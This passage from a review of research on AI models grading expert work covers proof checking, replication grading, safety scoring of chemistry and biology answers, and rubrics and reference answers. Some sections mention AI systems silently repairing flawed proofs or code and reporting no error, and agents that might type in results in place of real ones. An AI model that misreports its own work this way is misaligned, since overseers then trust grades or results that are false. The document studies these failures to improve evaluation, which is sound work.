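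A small model may not need training to check proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Olympiad proofs, without giving the models reference solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models were also less consistent. When asked about the same proof three times, they gave the same verdict all three times up to 25 percentage points less often than the frontier models did.

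The gap came almost entirely from flawed proofs. The open models' acceptance rate for these was on average 13 points higher than the frontier models', while the two groups rejected correct proofs about equally often. An open model sometimes repeated a wrong step and declared it valid. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and passed the proof as if that argument had been there. Given the example above, such a grader would infer that $n$ is even when its neighbours are odd, repair step 3 in its own reasoning and report no error.

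One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues found makes use of this habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark it incorrect if it needed any repair. Their final method calls the model 12 times with 8 different prompts and accepts a proof only if the model marks it correct in at least 8 of the calls. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, on a par with the frontier models. The gain is more convincing because they had tuned the prompts on a different model and mostly on different proofs.

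A strict instruction to check each step lowered GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27 points, because the model began to reject correct proofs.

### Rankings and individual grades

Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader shows that a grader can perform very differently when scoring AI systems overall than when grading single proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the grader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro given the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for 14 public models had a correlation of 0.96 with human experts' averages on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87, perhaps because systems under development at one company are closer in ability and so harder to rank.

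These correlations describe averages over 30 proofs, in which many individual errors cancel out. Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that a grader must individually classify as "correct", "almost", "partial" or "incorrect". The best model, o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25% for guessing. The graders see no reference solution or guidelines, which also makes the task harder. But ProofAutoGrader, which had both, still missed some large logical errors and marked down correct solutions that took an unusual route. Its developers recommend using it alongside human checks when an individual grade matters.

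Grading errors don't cancel out if they all favor passing a proof. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading about 1,300 AI-written proofs in ten university subjects. Seven general-purpose models then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including three-quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

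DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, at 72.2%, because its two kinds of error largely offset each other, not because it agreed with the experts most. It passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

Grade inflation also varied by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 below the experts and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous, and that in complex analysis they mark proofs down for omitting routine steps that an expert would let a writer skip.

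The inflation in combinatorics may be partly because more of the proofs were wrong, which gave a lenient grader more flawed proofs to accept. A grader that accepts every sound proof and 38% of flawed ones adds 19 percentage points to the pass rate when half the proofs are flawed, but only about 2 when one in twenty is. The share of flawed proofs can't explain the harshness in complex analysis, which must reflect a real difference in standards.

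GPT-5.2 Pro's scores did not move closer to the experts' under a stricter rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation was 0.69 under the ordinary rubric and 0.67 under the stricter one. The experts had graded by the ordinary rubric, so the stricter one was unlikely to improve agreement. The similar correlations suggest that the added rules had little effect on the model's grades.

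### Cheap graders and partial credit

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested whether cheap open models could replace frontier models for pass-or-fail decisions. Each AI grader saw a reference solution along with the proof. The table shows their agreement with human graders on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, where 6 or 7 points out of 7 counted as a pass.

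| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The two best open models were statistically no worse than either frontier model, and GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, but its average of 85.1% still matched Claude's single run. The open models trailed in Naik and colleagues' results, and the reference solution probably explains much of the discrepancy.

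No open model was reliably the best. DeepSeek overtook GPT-OSS on the full set of 1,000 proofs, and Gemma went from last to first on ProofBench, a separate collection released with *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). A team that wants to use one would need to test it on the kind of proof the team works with.

When Grayzel combined the three open models, a stricter voting rule let through fewer bad proofs but rejected more good ones. On the full set, a majority vote accepted 91% of the proofs that experts had passed, but experts had failed about a quarter of the proofs it accepted. Requiring all three models to pass a proof cut that share to one in seven, but it also accepted only 78% of the good proofs. The stricter rule suits a project that will build on the accepted proofs, since a false theorem can spoil the work that depends on it.

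Assigning partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof passes or fails. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues studied 48 solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted subtle errors into correct solutions, matching the errors to deductions in a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics competitions. Two experts graded the results from 0 to 7, and their agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.76. Every model tested with standard prompts stayed below 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

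This test is small and uses deliberately planted errors, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice. But it does cover the case that matters most for oversight, a nearly correct proof with a hidden error.

Ospanov and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on many more solutions into which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted errors. With the marking scheme, kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Without the scheme, kappa stayed below 0.1 for both. The test solutions came from the same synthetic process, so the models may have partly learned how Claude inserts errors.

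A method without training did better on the human-made set. For each possible grade from 0 to 7, the model argues that the grade is right, and then rates how fair the argument is. The method spends its remaining attempts on the most promising grades by choosing, in round $t$, the grade $g$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the average rating for that grade so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the method has tried it, and $c$ sets how much to favour grades with few tries. With 16 rounds, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with the best majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best at 0.66, it made no difference.

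### What a machine-checked proof leaves to check

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of these problems. A person or model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so no grader needs to search an accepted proof for a faulty step. Lean would reject step 3 of the example, because no valid argument shows that $n-1$ is even for every $n$. The verdict doesn't depend on how polished the writing is or change between runs, and nobody has to calibrate the program to a panel.

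Most proofs that people and models write are still in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formal language before software can check them. Naik and colleagues note that the breadth and ambiguity of such proofs make automatic translation difficult. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19% of the problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct informal proofs for nearly 83% of a sample from it. That gap is a poor guide to current systems, because Seed-Prover, a private agentic system, had already reached 50%.

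Translation can also change the proof. A model that formalizes the example might correct step 3 without saying so. Lean would then certify the repaired proof, even though the original is still wrong. OpenAI's Codex made a similar mistake when reviewing code, running its own rewrite of a program instead of the program it had to review. Such a repair does no harm if the aim is to establish the theorem, but if the aim is to grade a student or reward a model for sound reasoning, it gives credit for work that the student or model did not do.

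A proof that Lean accepts can still fail to solve the original problem if the formal statement doesn't match it. In the example, the task is to find the largest number that always divides $n^3 - n$. A model could formalize this as "6 divides $n^3 - n$ for every whole number $n$" and prove it, and Lean would accept the proof. But this statement omits the requirement that 6 be the largest such number, so Lean would also have accepted a proof for 3. Other formalizations are wrong because they add an assumption or define a term in a way that makes the theorem trivial. Lean can't detect any of these errors because it has no access to the problem's intended meaning.

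A grader, human or AI, therefore still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. In the example that means reading one line, but a research result can require reading many definitions that build on each other, and noticing a slight error in one of them takes knowledge of the field.

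## Which models judge scientific work best?

General-purpose models that reason at length agree fairly well with experts when they have a detailed checklist for the work. Agreement falls as grading depends more on judgment, and most models do no better than guessing when choosing between research proposals. Three studies compared AI graders with human experts, but none included a grader trained for science, so they can't show whether a specialist would do better.

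### Grading a replication

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. They spent several weeks on the rubric for each paper, working with one of its authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper, each meant to be small enough for an expert to check in 15 minutes. Grading a whole attempt can still take an expert tens of hours.

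Some criteria concern the code itself, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. Before grading, PaperBench runs the code again on a fresh machine, which helps to distinguish real results from numbers that an agent simply typed in. Each criterion is pass or fail. The rubric arranges them as a tree, in which the score of a branch $v$ is the weighted average of the scores of its parts:

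$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s(c_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is a part of the branch and $w_i$ is its importance.

Starace and colleagues prepared partial replications of five papers, graded them by hand, and checked how often five OpenAI models agreed with those grades. The models received the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files. F1 scores are averaged over the papers, and guessing scored 0.49.

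| Grader | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

The reasoning models (the last three) did best, as they did in code and mathematics. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which was nearly as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. They call it a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, but acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert and that nobody had tested it on submissions designed to fool it. All five models are now several generations old.

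A grader with 83% accuracy gets about one verdict in six wrong, and the effect on the final score depends on which verdicts those are. Suppose one branch carries three-quarters of a paper's weight, split equally among five criteria, and the other branch splits the remaining quarter equally among 50. A wrong verdict changes the total by 15 points in the first branch and by half a point in the second, but both count equally in per-criterion accuracy.

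The 83% figure may also not apply to the agents' own submissions. If the grader wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria, an agent that achieved nothing would score about 17%. But four of the six agents in the main experiment averaged between 2.6% and 6.0%, so the grader must have made fewer false passes on their work. One reason is that if a submission has no script to run, it automatically fails every criterion about running the code or matching results.

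Reading code is a poor substitute for running it. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. For attempts by o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48.

### Astronomy answers under two graders

Scientific questions with a reference solution should be easier to grade than a whole replication. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 204 written questions from the US astronomy Olympiad. GPT-5 compared each answer with the official solution and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. AstroSage 70B, a model trained further on astronomy, averaged 0.333, while the general-purpose GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708.

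The study is weak evidence against training on astronomy, because GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model to begin with. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of AstroSage's size, scored 0.260, about 0.07 below AstroSage. The smaller AstroSage 8B scored 0.101 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.017, but that version of Llama had apparently not been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older general model with that training, scored 0.120, slightly above AstroSage 8B.

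AstroSage only answered questions, so none of this shows how well it would grade. It might detect a wrong formula quickly and still grade long answers poorly, as LegalOne did with legal writing.

The study is more informative about the general-purpose graders. Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade five models' answers again:

| Model that answered | Score from GPT-5 | Score from Claude | Answers given the same score |
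|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.431 | 0.532 | 62% |
| AstroSage 70B | 0.333 | 0.363 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.328 | 0.488 | 61% |

Both graders score the same models highest, but their results differ on whether the astronomy model is competitive. AstroSage 70B ties with GPT-OSS 20B, a general model less than a third of its size, when GPT-5 is the grader, but trails it by 12.5 points when Claude is.

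Claude consistently graded GPT-OSS 20B more generously than GPT-5 did. Claude gave the higher score in about nine out of ten disagreements, if most of them were over half a point. The reason is unclear, and no astronomer checked the scores, so we don't know which grader was closer to an expert's view. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 20B, so GPT-5 was not favouring OpenAI's models across the board.

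### Chemical and biological safety

Experts also assess whether a scientific answer is dangerous. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 12 commercial models would help someone misuse chemistry or biology. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, gave two scores out of 100: a defense score for how well a model resisted five rounds of increasing pressure to help, and a harm score for how usable a harmful answer would be.

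Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the dialogues and 50 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores or the models' names.

| | Defense | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts (ICC) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between grader and experts' average (ICC) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation between grader and experts' average | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
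| Grader's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |

The experts agreed with each other far more than clinicians usually do, so disagreement among them can't explain the grader's errors. GPT-4o-mini ranked the dialogues and answers roughly correctly but scored them much too high. This version of the ICC penalizes such differences in leniency, whereas MedHELM removed them before calculating its ICC.

On defense, the grader's errors were largest for unsafe dialogues. It scored the 31 dialogues that it called safe an average of 17 points higher than the experts did, and the gap was 40 points for the eight that it called unsafe. Jin and colleagues also grouped the dialogues by the experts' verdicts and found that the grader understated unsafe behaviour most in the cases that the experts considered most severe.

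On harm, the pattern was reversed. The grader overstated the danger, and came closest to the experts on the most harmful answers.

Both patterns could come from a single tendency to give high scores. Scores can't exceed 100, so a grader with this tendency has the most room to overrate answers that the experts scored low. Low scores mean dangerous behaviour on the defense scale and mild answers on the harm scale. If this explanation is right, GPT-4o-mini was not especially lenient toward dangerous behaviour, but its defense scores for that behaviour were still too high.

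Jin and colleagues used the experts' scores to rescale the harm results, which lowered the 12 models' averages from 69–78 to 52–56. Subtracting 23.8 points from every defense score would have corrected the average but left the eight unsafe dialogues about 16 points too high.

One paper concludes that its grader, GPT-4o-mini, can rank models but cannot measure absolute risk. The evidence for ranking is strong on defense, where GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of five other graders. Some of that agreement may have been easy to reach, because the scoring rules give nearly full marks for empty replies, which three Claude models returned in more than two-thirds of their turns.

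GPT-4o-mini's harm ranking is less reliable. It had a correlation of 0.78 with the other graders' ranking. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other graders did, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for other families. This makes GPT models look about 5 or 6 points more dangerous, relative to other families, than they would under the other graders. Only 8.6 points separate the highest and lowest of the 12 models, so this difference could easily change their order.

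A stronger grader might do better than GPT-4o-mini, which was the weakest of the five graders in PaperBench and did only slightly better than guessing.

### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal is harder to grade than a replication or an exam answer because nobody has done the work yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks.

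The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their conversation 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion did seem to help when researchers were strongly confident in their scores. Agreement then rose from 59% to 68%, though each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

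The benchmark therefore uses only pairs where a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other. It limits each proposal to ten pairs, which leaves 92 pairs in total. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. For each pair, they randomly drew one score per proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. When the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this was the case for only 50 pairs.

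The models did much worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, and the other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce. General ability did not seem to help, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on other tasks but scored near chance here.

Fable 5's score of 60% is weak evidence by itself that it can judge proposals. If 19 models each guessed once on each of 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

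Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Combined with its overall score, this implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A model that guessed would be unlikely to do so badly, even on 18 pairs.

Fable 5 seems to have applied a standard that the researchers did not share. Under the rubric, graders were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models did. Based on their written explanations, the question appeared to drive 42% of choices between proposals that answered the same question, compared with 5% of other choices. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Reversing the order of a pair also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

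### Could training help?

A grader trained on researchers' scores might learn their standard, as PrecepTron learned the standard of physicians. Baig and colleagues have 540 final scores, four for each of 135 proposals. That is more than PrecepTron's developers recommend starting with, so the number of scores may not be the main obstacle to training such a grader.

Disagreement among researchers is a bigger problem. They agree only about half the time, so a model has little shared standard to learn and might instead learn what particular researchers like. Baig and colleagues found a hint of this when they put examples of past preferences in the prompt, because models often looked for techniques that a given researcher favoured. The examples helped some models, including Kimi K3, which reached 66% with examples and the rubric, but they lowered Opus 5's score from 51% to 41%.

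Keeping only the confident judgments would give cleaner labels but take a lot of expert time. Researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion for every five questions, or about 90 hours in total, which is nearly an hour for each of the 92 pairs. A benchmark this small can also detect only large improvements, since the margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way.

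Results on other tests of research judgment are mixed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests choices that arise during long research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. This is a much better result than Fable 5's similar score on TASTE, because a choice counts only if the model gets it right with the options presented in both orders.

Researchers could also judge papers by later outcomes, such as citations, instead of expert opinion. *TastyBench* asked models to compare summaries of papers and predict which would gather citations faster. Near-frontier models did badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. A paper may attract them because its topic is fashionable.

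*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had models write proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This tests whether models can propose research, not grade it. It also rewards following the field, so a proposal better than anything researchers published that year would score badly.

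## Can expertise be supplied in the prompt instead?

A general model can often grade expert work well without further training if an expert supplies a correct reference answer or criteria written for the question. Telling the model it is an expert adds little. Rubrics and reference answers that models write for themselves are much less reliable than those written by experts.

Few studies directly compare prompting with training, and their results conflict. In law, a reference answer helped Qwen3-8B more than training on 39,000 pairs did. In medicine, training worked better than prompting for Qwen3-32B, the model behind PrecepTron.

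| Material in the prompt | What it can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expert persona | A cue to use what the model already knows | New knowledge |
| Scored examples | A panel's standard and leniency | Facts about cases unlike the examples |
| Rubric | What to check and how much it counts | The knowledge to tell whether an answer meets a criterion |
| Reference answer | One correct answer | Other correct answers |
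| Retrieved sources | Facts to check claims against | Facts that the search missed |
| Tools | Exact calculations and test results | A decision about what to calculate or test |

### Personas and examples

An expert persona is an instruction such as "You are an experienced dietitian". It may lead a model to apply professional standards from its training data, but it can't supply new facts. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, a persona barely changed GPT-4's agreement with experts.

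Scored examples contain more information. For example, if physicians gave 4 out of 5 to a list of diagnoses that narrowly missed the right one, a grader can infer how lenient the physicians were. But the grader still has to work out the general rule from a few cases, and models differ in how well they do this. Examples helped o3-mini grade patient summaries but made Qwen3-32B less accurate on consultation notes.

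### Rubrics

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot how to treat a bladder infection. The chatbot recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, gives the usual dose, lists side effects and explains when to see a doctor. A grader given the criterion "the answer is complete and clear" would probably pass this response.

A pharmacist might instead write "warns that this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding". The answer fails that criterion. A large general model was probably trained on text about this interaction and could confirm it if asked, but nothing in the generic criterion directs the model to check for it.

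The pharmacist's criterion is useful only for this pair of drugs. A broader one, such as "checks each recommended drug against the patient's other medicines", covers more cases but requires the grader to know the interactions or look them up.

General models given detailed criteria from experts can apply them about as consistently as the experts do. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, had models and pairs of experts decide whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.605 and o4-mini at 0.603, while the two experts agreed with each other at 0.589. Unlike MedHELM, the study compared the models with each expert separately rather than with the experts' average.

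Larger models also make better use of detailed instructions. In Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, the task was to turn sensor data from an oil or gas well into a sentence for the daily drilling report. Graders compared each sentence with a reference in one of three ways:

- **Simple prompt:** the grader gives one overall score.
- **Weighted criteria:** the grader applies eight criteria and combines them into one score itself. Half of the weight is on whether the main drilling operation matches, and 6.25% is on minor details.
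- **External aggregation:** the grader scores the criteria, and a separate program combines the scores.

Benzine and colleagues report that instructions based on experts' annotations had a larger advantage over the simple prompt in larger models. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters tracked the field's requirements well. Smaller ones missed errors in numbers and terminology and misapplied the weights, so the detailed prompt could make their scores worse. The researchers recommend leaving the arithmetic to a program. The study covers one narrow task, but it suggests that an organization limited to a small local model may gain less from an expert's rubric than one that can use a large model.

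### Why model-written rubrics stay generic

Experts' time is expensive, so many developers have a model write the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judging accuracy by 27% on average over 1,147 difficult comparisons. According to the survey, model-written rubrics emphasise surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements, such as whether a task is feasible or safe. Giving the model more computing time did not close the gap.

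*RubricBench* (2026) includes a request for Java code that converts any query written in the database language SQL into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric required the answer to say that handling every case isn't feasible. The model's rubric listed implementation requirements, such as using particular libraries. An answer that claimed to handle every case failed the human rubric but passed the model's. A model that doesn't notice the problem with a request when answering it is unlikely to notice the problem when writing the rubric.

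A model may also lack information about what an examiner wants to measure. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compared rubrics for short answers in school science. In one set, the teachers' rubric mainly covered the number and variety of scientific questions a pupil posed, while the model's rubric gave credit for depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. Both standards are reasonable, but they would produce different grades.

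Some human guidance helps. The best method in *RubricBench* at recovering the human criteria started from broad criteria that people had written, but it recovered only 53.8%. *RubricRAG* (2026) showed models existing rubrics for similar questions, many of them about health. This made the wording of new rubrics more like that of human ones, but the match in meaning did not improve as much.

### Grading questions the grader can't answer

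A reference answer gives the grader the result it would otherwise have to work out. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer correct or incorrect.

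In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays \$3,000 at the start and \$9,000 at the end of each year. The accounting rule spreads the total of \$21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months to December 2023 is \$7,875. A grader that doesn't know the rule might accept \$3,000, the amount the company paid in 2023.

Krumdick and colleagues had five of the models choose the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. They split the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows agreement with the human verdicts (kappa) when the grader had no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written one.

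| Grader | Answered correctly: none | Own | Human | Answered incorrectly: none | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

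Without a human reference, every grader did worse on the questions it couldn't answer. Those questions may be harder to grade for other reasons, but a human reference removed most of the gap for the two strongest graders, so they mainly lacked the answer. Using a model's own wrong answer as the reference didn't help and may have done some harm.

A good reference can matter more than a stronger grader. When the models marked answers one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references.

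These results may overstate the benefit, because the people who marked the answers used the same references and were told to treat them as correct. In a further test, GPT-4o's answers also worked well as references on questions it had answered correctly, which partly addresses this concern. Average kappa across the five graders was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with human ones. An expert could therefore check a model's draft instead of writing a reference.

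Someone has to check the references. Of the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Each finance question and its reference took about an hour to write and verify. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark or a training set, where one reference can be used to grade many answers to the same question. It is hard to justify for monitoring AI summaries of patients' records, because each patient would need a new reference that takes as much work to write as the summary.

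### When a reference misleads

A correct answer can differ from the reference. Suppose the reference for the woman on warfarin recommends nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic less likely to interact with warfarin. A grader might fail an answer that recommends fosfomycin, another reasonable choice, because it names a different drug.

The opposite error is more dangerous. An answer might recommend nitrofurantoin, as the reference does, but also ibuprofen for the pain. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, but a grader that looks for overlap with the reference would pass the answer. Lasik and colleagues found errors of this kind in Polish medical exams.

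Rules about acceptable differences can prevent some of these mistakes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) has a grader compare answers about companies' annual reports with human-written ones. The grader's instructions allow for rounding, different units and small variations in names. For questions about key financial figures, an answer must include at least 60% of the figures in the human-written answer and all of the main ones, such as revenue. Such rules work well for numbers, but nobody could list every acceptable treatment or legal argument in advance.

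Graders may also ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and tested whether 13 general models still graded by the reference they received. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% with correct references to 49.8% with wrong ones. Worked examples did not help, and asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop from 49 points to 34.

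Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less prone to this error, but the problem seems much smaller in newer models that reason at length. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

The replacements were artificial, but a real reference can conflict with what a model learned in training if a law or clinical guideline has since changed. A grader is also sometimes right to overrule a reference. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave graders wrong references, average kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference. In some cases, the grader spotted the mistake and graded the answer correctly.

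### Building a rubric from reference solutions

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, combined references with rubrics to give partial credit for Olympiad proofs. They collected several correct solutions to each problem from an online forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade in five steps:

1. Group the reference solutions by similarity.
2. Choose the group most like the new solution.
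3. Break the reference into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide seven points among the main ideas and write rules for partial credit.
5. Look for errors in the new solution and contradictions with the reference, then grade by the rubric.

In one version, the model also rates how hard each main idea is to think of, from 1 to 5. Idea $i$, with rating $a_i$, is then worth

$$7 \times \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

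points. Three ideas rated 1, 2 and 4 would be worth 1, 2 and 4 points. Another version gives points for milestones, the intermediate results that a solution has proved, even if it reached them by another route.

The table shows agreement with human grades, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, on two sets of AI-written solutions, one from MathArena and one covering 90 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

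| Method | MathArena | Olympiad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no reference | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Reference, no rubric | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Reference and rubric | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Rubric weighted by difficulty | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Rubric based on milestones | 0.73 | 0.71 |

On both sets, adding a rubric helped more than adding the reference alone. The single prompt already recognized complete solutions but scored weak ones too high, rarely below 3. Averaging several grades from the single prompt didn't consistently improve the results, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

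Gemini wrote these rubrics itself, yet they were specific enough to help, presumably because it worked from correct human solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test a rubric written without such solutions. They also compared several versions on the same two small sets, so the differences between the best ones may be due to chance. The method takes less computation than it appears to, because only the second and fifth steps have to run again for each new solution.

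### Retrieved sources and tools

If no reference exists, a developer can give the grader source documents instead. This works when a passage contains the answer, but many scientific questions depend on more papers than a prompt can hold. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested graders on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of one type of cell. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six AI systems answered the questions, and about 20% of their answers were correct.

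| Grader | Kappa, question and answer only | With retrieved material | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

As in the finance study, small models given the correct answer graded better than a frontier model without it. Giving Claude up to eight retrieved passages per question barely helped. Eight passages can't confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. They also helped little with questions about a single paper, where Claude accepted 30% of wrong answers with the passages and 35% without them. A paper may report many cells, and it is often unclear from a passage which one the question is about.

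Claude's near-perfect score with the correct answer is not evidence of scientific judgment, since the task was then mostly to compare two numbers.

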